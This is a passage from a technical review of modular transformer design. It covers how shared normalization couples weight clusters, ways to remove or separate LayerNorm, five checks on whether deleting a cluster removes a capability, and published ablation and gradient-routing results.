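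Some neurons appear to work mainly through LayerNorm's divisor. Confidence neurons, in the last MLP, have large weights but change the scores of all tokens almost equally, which by itself has almost no effect on the softmax. But they also lengthen the residual stream, so LayerNorm shrinks all the scores and the model becomes less certain. Baroni and colleagues replaced the activations of three such neurons with their averages, both in GPT-2 Medium and in a version without LayerNorm. The loss rose only in the original model. A confidence neuron in one cluster can therefore regulate the predictions of every other cluster, and deleting its cluster stops this regulation.

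Training with a penalty could make this problem worse. Once the cross-cluster weights are near zero, the normalization divisor is one of the few ways left for clusters to influence each other, and using it doesn't raise the penalty. The divisor is only one number per token at each normalization, but it could still make one cluster's output depend on how active another cluster is.

### Normalizing each cluster separately

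The most direct remedy gives each cluster its own divisor, computed from its own coordinates:

yᶜ = xᶜ / √(‖xᶜ‖² / d_c),

where d_c is the number of coordinates in cluster c. In the example, B's normalized values stay at 1 whether A is 0, 1 or 3. For GPT-2 small with four clusters, each normalization would work on four groups of 192 coordinates. If LayerNorm also subtracts a separate mean for each group, the small edges from centring no longer cross between clusters.

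Normalizing each cluster separately is not a new operation. *Transformers without Normalization* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists group normalization, a method from image networks, among the variants that use the same formula over a different range of values. If each cluster has its own divisor and no weights connect different clusters, the layers of the model consist of independent transformers.

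Separate normalization discards the relative size of the clusters' activations. The stream (3, 3, 1, 1) becomes (1, 1, 1, 1), so a component that reads from both clusters receives no signal that A's activations were three times as large as B's. This matters little if the penalty is meant to prevent such components, but it is a drawback for the one-way design, in which B may read from A. Separate normalization also amplifies noise in a nearly inactive cluster, because it divides by a very small number. A larger constant in the divisor would limit this.

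No published study appears to have combined separate divisors with a clusterability penalty in a language model, so the effect on loss is unknown. Switching a pretrained model to separate divisors would change its function and require fine-tuning. In a new model, the clusters would be part of the architecture, and rotations that mix them would no longer preserve the function.

### Freezing the divisor

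Fine-tuning can also make the divisor a constant. In *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, Heimersheim (2024) replaced the standard deviation in GPT-2 small's LayerNorms with its average over a few texts. Freezing all of them at once broke the model irreparably, and its loss either stayed far above 20 or became undefined. Freezing them one at a time, with fine-tuning in between, worked. Heimersheim froze those at the MLP inputs first, then the queries and keys, then the values, and then the final normalization. The first token and end-of-text markers have much larger standard deviations than other tokens, so they had their own constant until late in the process. The procedure took about 500 million tokens and two hours on one GPU.

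The best model without LayerNorm had a loss of 3.000 nats on OpenWebText (web pages similar to GPT-2's training data), compared with 2.966 for a model that had the same fine-tuning but kept LayerNorm. On the Pile, a more varied collection of text, the losses were 2.900 and 2.850. Accuracy on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose sensible endings for short passages, was 29.5% compared with 30.0%. Heimersheim estimates that a 0.05 increase in loss is equivalent to shrinking the model from 117 million to 93 million parameters.

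Baroni and colleagues extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters, by adding a loss term that keeps the standard deviation similar across tokens. Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, instead fade out all the chosen normalizations together. For RMSNorm, each layer computes

g × (x / r) D_γ + (1 − g) × c x D_γ̃,

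where r is the usual divisor, c is a constant and γ̃ is a second set of gains. Training lowers g gradually from 1 to 0. The rest is a fixed scaling that can merge with the next matrix. They used a version for LayerNorm on GPT-2. The table compares losses on OpenWebText.

| GPT-2 size | Fine-tuned with LayerNorm | Baroni and colleagues, no LayerNorm | Kanavalau and colleagues, final LayerNorm only | Kanavalau and colleagues, no LayerNorm |
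|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3.013 | 3.080 | 3.058 | 3.069 |
| Medium | 2.739 | 2.764 | 2.755 | 2.772 |
| Large | 2.624 | 2.638 | 2.628 | 2.623 |
| XL | 2.480 | 2.505 | 2.514 | 2.531 |

Removing LayerNorm increases the loss by at most 0.07 nats, but this average doesn't reflect some failures. On the Pile, Baroni and colleagues' XL model had a mean loss of 130 because it made extremely confident wrong predictions on a very small number of sequences. Its median loss was 1.09, close to the original model's 1.01. Their models were generally overconfident, and longer fine-tuning didn't close the gap in loss. Kanavalau and colleagues' XL model without LayerNorm had a loss of 2.65 on the Pile, so the extreme failure is avoidable.

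Kanavalau and colleagues also removed normalization while training models with 1 to 30 million parameters from scratch on children's stories. Loss rose by 0.7–1.5% when the researchers kept the final normalization and by 0.8–1.8% when they removed it too. These results don't show whether the method works in pretraining at the scale of current models.

The final normalization is the hardest to remove because it stops the model from lowering the prediction loss by simply lengthening the last vector. Lengthening that vector multiplies all the scores by a constant above 1, which lowers the loss further once the correct token has the highest score. Without the final normalization, the scores grew rapidly until Kanavalau and colleagues added a loss term that holds the vector's length near a target.

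Keeping the final divisor is a reasonable compromise for clusters. If the layers no longer share a divisor, deleting A leaves B's computations in the layers unchanged. With RMSNorm, the final divisor then only rescales B's token scores by one positive factor at each position. This changes the confidence of B's predictions but not which token scores highest.

Freezing the standard deviation at a constant σ̄ also completes the edge weights, because each reading matrix then has the edges W′/σ̄. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* makes the same correction for batch normalization. Elhage and colleagues note that when the divisor varies, we can't easily compare paths through different sets of layers, because each layer rescales its input by a different amount for every token. We could also insert average divisors into the graph without changing the model. This would make the layers more comparable,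 but it would require data and wouldn't remove the coupling.

### Training without normalization

The small transformers of Liu and colleagues and of Golechha and colleagues had no LayerNorm, but larger models usually need a replacement for it. Zhu and colleagues propose Dynamic Tanh, which treats each coordinate separately:

y_i = γ_i tanh(α x_i) + β_i.

The scale α is a single learned number per layer, and tanh squashes large values towards 1 or −1. With α = 0.5 and a gain of 1, B's coordinates in the earlier example become 0.46 whether A is 0, 1 or 3.

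Zhu and colleagues used the method to train models with the Llama architecture on 200 billion tokens. Training loss was 0.01 higher than with RMSNorm in the models with 7 and 13 billion parameters (1.60 against 1.59 for the smaller one). At 34 and 70 billion parameters, the losses matched to two decimals, and average scores on 15 benchmark tasks were the same at every size. The method needs some tuning in language models. The best starting value of α was 0.8 for attention and 0.2 elsewhere in the 7-billion-parameter model, but 0.2 and 0.05 in the largest. The squashing is also essential, since training diverged when they removed tanh from image transformers but kept α.

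A later comparison was less favourable to Dynamic Tanh. In *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained the smallest GPT-2 and measured a validation loss of 2.97 with Dynamic Tanh, even after tuning α, and 2.94 with LayerNorm. Their own replacement, which uses the error function, similar in shape to tanh, matched LayerNorm's validation loss of 2.94 but had a slightly higher training loss (2.970 against 2.948). The two papers share authors, so neither is an independent test of the approach.

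These functions remove the shared divisor but apply a nonlinearity to each coordinate between the stream and the reading matrices. For small values, tanh(αx) is close to αx, so an edge weight of αγ_i times the stored weight is accurate. For large values, this weight overstates the connection, and the error would be greatest for the outlier coordinates described earlier. Virtual weights and composition scores also become approximations, because they assume that a later component reads a linear function of what an earlier one wrote. Rotating the stream would also change the model's output, because tanh acts on each stored coordinate separately. This ties the computation to the coordinates in the graph, which helps a penalty on individual coordinates but rules out searching for a better basis after training.

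## Testing whether separate clusters give separable capabilities

A clusterability score measures only a model's weights, so a model can have an excellent score and still lose the wrong abilities, or none, when researchers delete a cluster. Five checks can show where clustering in the weights fails to carry over to behaviour. The first two need only the weights, the third needs ordinary text, the fourth needs text sorted by capability, and the fifth needs further training, so running them in this order takes the least effort.

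### 1. Rewrite the weights

Researchers first rewrite the trained model's weights in ways that preserve its function, then recompute the clusterability score. In a transformer, they can rotate the residual stream, change the basis inside each head, move gains between the normalization layers and the weights, and rescale neurons where the nonlinear function allows it. The outputs should stay the same up to rounding error, so comparing them also tests the code.

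If rescaling the weights or changing the basis inside a head changes the score, a good score may only reflect how the model stores its weights. The fix is to use a score that these changes don't affect. If only a rotation changes the score, a low score is inconclusive, but a perfect score is still valid evidence.

Random rewrites show only that the score can change. A stricter check is to take a model trained without the penalty and search for the rescaling that gives the best score. If rescaling alone raises C from 0.25 to 0.9, then a C of 0.9 in a penalized model is not evidence that training separated anything.

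### 2. Shuffle the weights

The next step compares the model's score with the scores of copies whose weights have been shuffled. If the copies score as well as the real model, the score reflects how many weights are small rather than where they are. With 19 copies, a model without any structure would outscore all of them only one time in 20.

A strong penalty on fixed blocks makes this check easy to pass. Pythia-70m reached a C of 0.966 with four clusters, and shuffling its matrices would bring C back to about 0.25. The check matters more for clusters that an algorithm finds in a finished model, because such algorithms return clusters even when none exist. Passing shows that the weights are arranged in groups, but the check doesn't test what those groups do.

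### 3. Disturb one cluster

Even perfect weights can leave paths between clusters that the graph doesn't contain. To find them, we can run the model on two texts, then repeat the first run with cluster A's activations in one layer replaced by those from the second text. Let b be cluster B's activations in a later layer on the first text, b′ their values after the replacement, and b″ their values on the second text. Then

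leak(A→B) = mean ‖b′ − b‖² / mean ‖b″ − b‖².

A leak of 0 means B doesn't respond to A, and a leak of 1 means replacing A changes B as much as replacing the whole text does. In the small 0.9/0.1 layer from the first section, with independent inputs that vary equally, the leak is 0.01/0.82, or about 0.012. After twelve such layers it is 0.43, although C is 0.988 in every layer.

A large leak in a model with a near-perfect score usually means that the graph is missing something, such as a shared normalization divisor or a softmax that two clusters both feed. Repeating the test with the divisors and attention patterns frozen at their original values shows whether the leak came through either of them. If the leak remains, signals are crossing between clusters through weights that the score left out, or through many weights that were each too small to matter individually.

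Replacing activations also disturbs the network less than deleting the cluster, because deletion changes the scale of the remaining activations at each normalization. Researchers who plan to delete it should therefore measure the leak with A set to zero as well.

### 4. Switch it off

The fourth check is to ablate the cluster and measure the target capability and all other capabilities. The baseline is to repeat this with random sets of neurons and heads of equal size from the same layers.

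| Damage to the target | Damage to the rest | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| More than random | No more than random | The cluster serves mainly the target |
| More than random | More than random | The cluster does something that many capabilities need |
| No more than random | More than random | The cluster serves other capabilities |
| No more than random | No more than random | The cluster is idle, or other components can replace it |

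Hod and colleagues designed a test of this kind for image classifiers. They clustered each network's weight graph, split the clusters by layer, and compared each piece with 19 random sets of neurons from the same layer. They recorded the overall drop in accuracy and the range of drops across classes, which is large when a piece matters for some classes but not others.

The pieces often mattered to the network as a whole, but not to particular classes. In VGG-16, a large network trained on ImageNet, deleting a typical piece reduced accuracy about 1.5 times as much as deleting a random set of neurons, but the range of the reductions across classes was only about two-thirds as large as for a random set. In ResNet18, the only network with skip connections, deleting a typical piece did slightly less damage than deleting a random set. Clusters based on correlated activations gave similar results.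 Grouping neurons by their connections thus found parts that work together, but those parts didn't correspond to the categories a user might want to remove.

Ablation can also make removal look more complete than it is. If deleting a cluster makes every Spanish word very unlikely, the loss on Spanish text rises steeply even if the remaining weights still encode Spanish grammar. Shilov and colleagues correct for this by training a bias on the logits before measuring the loss.

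### 5. Retrain on the removed capability

The last check is to fine-tune the ablated model briefly on the target capability and record how quickly the capability returns. This should be compared with how quickly a model trained without data for that capability learns it. If the ablated model improves much faster, the remaining clusters still hold most of the capability, and the deletion only cut off access to it. If both models improve at the same rate, the deletion worked as well as leaving the capability out of training.

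The amount of retraining has to be fixed in advance, because any model relearns eventually. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) retrain on 512 sequences, about half a million tokens, and keep the checkpoint with the lowest loss. They describe this as a limited adversary and expect even models that never saw the data to recover partly with more retraining.

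The comparison model should have the same clusters and the same clusterability penalty, so that the missing text is the only difference. This requires a second training run, which is practical for small models but expensive for large ones.

### The edges that removal depends on

Deleting a cluster doesn't affect the others if they take no input from it, but the n-cut penalizes connections into and out of a cluster equally.

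Suppose a layer has a core cluster that handles ordinary language and a specialist cluster that handles chemistry. Each cluster has one input and one output, joined by a weight of 3. If the core's input also feeds the specialist's output with a weight of 2, both clusters have a volume of 8, and the n-cut is 2/8 + 2/8 = 0.5. If the weight of 2 instead connects the specialist's input to the core's output, the n-cut is still 0.5.

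In the first version, deleting the specialist does not affect the core. In the second, deleting it changes the core's output from 3a + 2b to 3a, where a and b are the two inputs. The n-cut therefore penalizes the most natural design for a language model, a shared core that feeds several specialists.

A directed score can tell them apart. Let w(a→b) be the total weight of the connections that carry signals from cluster a to cluster b. For a cluster r that researchers may want to remove,

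D(r) = Σ_{b≠r} w(r→b) / Σ_{b≠r} Σ_a w(a→b).

This is the share of the retained clusters' incoming weight that comes from r. For the specialist, it is 0 in the first version and 2/5 (0.4) in the second. Removing the core from the first version would also give 0.4, which is correct because the specialist depends on the core.

In a transformer, the penalty would apply to the weights in the reading matrices through which another cluster's neuron or head reads a specialist's coordinates, and to the weights in the writing matrices through which a specialist writes to another cluster's coordinates. It would not apply to weights that carry information from the core to the specialists. With one core and three specialists of equal size, 9 of the 16 blocks in each matrix have to be zero, compared with 12 for full separation. GPT-2 small would keep about 37 million of its layer weights, compared with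 about 21 million under full separation.

Composition scores also have a direction, from an earlier component to a later one, so a penalty on them could leave out the pairs in which the core comes first.

The directed score doesn't penalize a network in which the core does all the computation and the specialists stay empty. D is then 0 for every specialist, but removing a specialist removes no capability. The n-cut discourages this because a cluster with few internal connections adds nearly 1 to the total. A directed penalty therefore needs some other pressure to move capabilities out of the core, and the fourth check would detect whether that pressure is missing.

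### What ablations of transformers have shown

No published study appears to have run all five checks on a language model trained with a clusterability penalty. Golechha and colleagues came closest with their ablations, and withdrew the claim that the clusters specialize. Most other evidence comes from models trained without such a penalty, and the researchers usually chose the groups by looking at activations.

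In *Modularity in Transformers*, Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman (2024) looked for MLP neurons in the language model Mistral 7B that are unusually active on one kind of text. They removed these neurons until next-token prediction accuracy on that text fell by about 20%. This took 3.4% of the neurons on average, though the percentage varied widely between kinds of text.

Some capabilities separated fairly well. Removing the neurons for code left the model with 78% of its original accuracy on code, 80% on GitHub files, 86% on the programming forum Stack Exchange, and at least 93% on all the other texts. Removing the neurons for PubMed Central, a collection of medical papers, had a broader effect, leaving 65% of the original accuracy on exam questions in professional medicine. That could be a success or a failure, depending on whether the aim was to remove the papers or to keep the medical knowledge.

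The effects were often one-sided. Removing the neurons for patents left 78% of the accuracy on chemistry, the same drop as on patents, but removing the neurons for chemistry had no measurable effect on patents. The gap was even larger between philosophy papers and the proceedings of the European Parliament. Removing the neurons for philosophy left only 44% of the accuracy on the proceedings, while removing the neurons for the proceedings left 98% on philosophy. These results fit the argument that dependence has a direction, but they don't prove it, because the team removed a different number of neurons for each kind of text, and removing more neurons would do more damage everywhere.

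The damage table doesn't include a comparison with an equal number of random neurons, so it doesn't show how much of the effect comes from choosing the right ones. The team did repeat the selection in a copy of the model with random, untrained weights, and found a similar pattern of overlap between related texts, though with different magnitudes. Part of the apparent organization therefore comes from similarities between the texts rather than from anything the model learned.

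In an image transformer, the team found that the method was much less selective when it removed enough neurons to cut accuracy on a class by 80% instead of 50%. They suspect that attention, which they left untouched, still carried a strong signal about the class. If so, a penalty that covers only the MLPs may not be enough to separate capabilities.

Pochinkov and colleagues grouped the neurons in each layer by the similarity of their input weights and tested whether the neurons associated with one kind of text fell into a few of these groups. These neurons were more concentrated in a few groups in the trained model than in the untrained one. In Mistral, though, the match was weaker in the middle layers, where the model does much of its processing, than in the early and late layers. Clusters of input weights therefore only partly indicate what neurons do.

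Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, included a better baseline, a random division of neurons into groups of equal size. They studied two language models: Switch Transformer, which has built-in experts, and T5, for which they sorted each layer's neurons into experts after training. They then tested how well each neuron's activation predicted 576 properties of text, such as the sense of an ambiguous word or the truth of a stated fact. They counted an expert as functional if it contained significantly more of the most predictive neurons than expected by chance. The table shows the share of experts that were functional, and the same share for the random groups.

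| Model and grouping | Word senses | Facts | Language tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5, random groups | 25.2% | 6.1% | 0.7% |
| T5, experts | 33.8% | 21.4% | 12.0% |
| Switch Transformer, random groups | 22.6% | 5.2% | 0.3% |
| Switch Transformer, experts | 35.4% | 26.0% | 21.9% |

For word senses, random groups of neurons show most of the effect seen in the experts, because the same neurons predict many senses and any group containing a few of them looks specialized. The experts differ from random groups much more clearly for facts and tasks.

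When the team added noise to about 3% of T5's experts, chosen for their value to four language tasks, average accuracy fell by nearly 30%, to the level of guessing. Above a certain amount of noise, adding it to whole experts did more damage than adding it to the same number of individually chosen neurons, so the neurons in an expert seem to work together. But the noise also hurt performance on five tasks that weren't used to choose the experts. These experts serve language tasks in general, so deleting them wouldn't remove one task and leave the others intact.

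The Switch Transformer experiment comes closer to a retraining test. Zhang and colleagues blocked a task's functional experts in the model's last four layers, then fine-tuned the model on that task. It averaged 72.78 over seven tasks, compared with 73.23 for the unrestricted model. With fine-tuning, the other experts could do nearly everything the functional ones had done, so the group a model normally uses for a task isn't necessarily the only one that can perform it.

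Redundancy of this kind also weakens the fourth check. When researchers delete an attention head, later components often compensate, which is known as the Hydra effect. Kerce (2026), in *Engineering Verifiable Modularity in Transformers via Per-Layer Supervision*, tried to prevent this through training. Two models had the same design, with six layers of six heads and separate streams for token identity and context, but in one of them every layer was also trained to predict the next token. A layer with its own training signal should be less likely to become a backup for others.

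Deleting a chosen pair of heads lowered the probability of correct capitalization by 11.4 percentage points in the model with supervision at every layer and by 2.1 in the control. For matching pronouns to gender, deleting another pair lowered it by 2.0 and 0.3 points. Kerce reports effects 5 to 23 times as large as in the control, but the evidence behind these ratios is thin:

- The capitalization test had only 8 cases and the gender test 16.
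- A chart in the same paper gives the capitalization effects as 2.7 and 0.7 points.
- The ratio of 23 comes from 50 harder pronoun problems, on which deletion slightly raised the probability of the right answer, by 1.15 points against 0.05. The confidence intervals of both averages include zero.

The chart also shows that deleting the control's capitalization heads lowered its gender score by 3.3 points, more than deleting either pair did in the supervised model. This supports the claim that the supervised model keeps the two tasks further apart, but not the claim that the control simply compensates for deleted heads. The strongest result is that effects on the pronoun problems varied about ten times as much in the supervised model, with a standard deviation of 6.32 points against 0.63. All these results concern the heads' activations, and the study didn't score the weights for clusters.

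*Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, 2024) does test a penalty on weights, but in small MLPs trained on MNIST images. Nainani trained them with Liu and colleagues' full method, with parts of it, and without any penalty. Nainani then ran an automated search for the circuit that detects circles, copying activations from images of an 8 into runs on images of a 3, and a second search for the circuit that detects straight lines.

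| Training | Circle circuit's error | Line circuit's error | Connections missing from circle circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 1.27 | 1.33 | 98.6% |
| Penalty on all weights only | 2.34 | 1.38 | 95.5% |
| No penalty | 8.94 | 7.12 | 86.4% |

The error is the difference between the circuit's output scores and those of the whole network. An ordinary penalty on weight size produced most of the improvement. Placing connected neurons close together helped further with circles, but for lines the difference was well within the margin of error. For circles, the search was less than 2% faster than in the dense network. Smaller, more accurate circuits are useful for interpretation, but Nainani didn't remove any circuits, so the study doesn't show whether the network could lose its circle detector and keep its other abilities.

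### Assigning capabilities by label

In gradient routing, researchers label the training text and control which parameters each label can update. With a clusterability penalty, they restrict the weights and then find out what each cluster does. Cloud and colleagues introduced gradient routing in *Gradient Routing* (2024). They trained a model on children's stories, deleted the parameters reserved for one kind of story, and retrained it on 4 to 64 of those stories. They compared it with a model that had never seen such stories and one that had the same treatment without routing, as the fifth check requires.

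Shilov and colleagues provide the clearest relearning figures. They trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia, reserved some heads and neurons for biology, and deleted them after training. The model then needed fine-tuning on 92 million tokens of biology to return to the loss of an ordinary model. A model trained without the biology articles needed 85 million, and one trained without medicine, chemistry and environmental science as well needed 92 million. After RMU, a method that suppresses knowledge in a finished model, 13 million were enough. By this measure, deleting the reserved parameters worked as well as leaving the subject out of the training data. Training this way was about 6% less efficient on general knowledge.

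Roland and colleagues add a small removable module for each capability to every MLP, beside a core that is always active. They express performance as the fraction of an ordinary model's training compute that would give the same loss. On children's stories divided by topic, the model scored 0.95 on topics whose modules remained, compared with 0.96 for models trained without the unwanted topics. On one removed topic, it scored 0.61, compared with 0.65 for those models. Both scores on the removed topic are well above 0 because a model learns much of what it needs for one kind of story from all the others, and removing a module can't remove those general skills.

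In a larger test, models with 800 million parameters had removable modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. After brief retraining, models with a module removed were still about as weak in its subject as models that had never seen it, and much weaker than models treated with unlearning methods. This was true even though the core also learned from about half of the specialist batches. The results were similar for models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

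Neither method limits the weights between the removable part and the rest. The reserved heads and modules read from the whole residual stream and write back to it, so a weight graph would show connections everywhere and C would probably be low. The retained part still works after removal because its training included running without the removable part, as in Shilov and colleagues' Spanish experiment. Roland and colleagues train the core this way by running most general text through it alone. The training data, rather than missing edges, creates the one-way dependence that the directed score describes. A low clusterability score therefore doesn't rule out clean removal.

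Reserving parameters for a capability requires researchers to choose that capability before training and label text for it. The labels can be incomplete. Shilov and colleagues found that unlabelled text about the target still mostly updated the reserved parameters, and that removal held up better than data filtering when some labels were missing. A clusterability penalty needs no labels, but it gives researchers no way to choose what a cluster will contain. No comparable relearning figures appear to exist for it.

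*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies routing after pretraining. It freezes models of up to 32 billion parameters and directs unwanted behaviour into an adapter, a small set of added weights. Because the original weights never change, deleting the adapter can remove only what the model learned during this later training, not any dangerous knowledge from pretraining.
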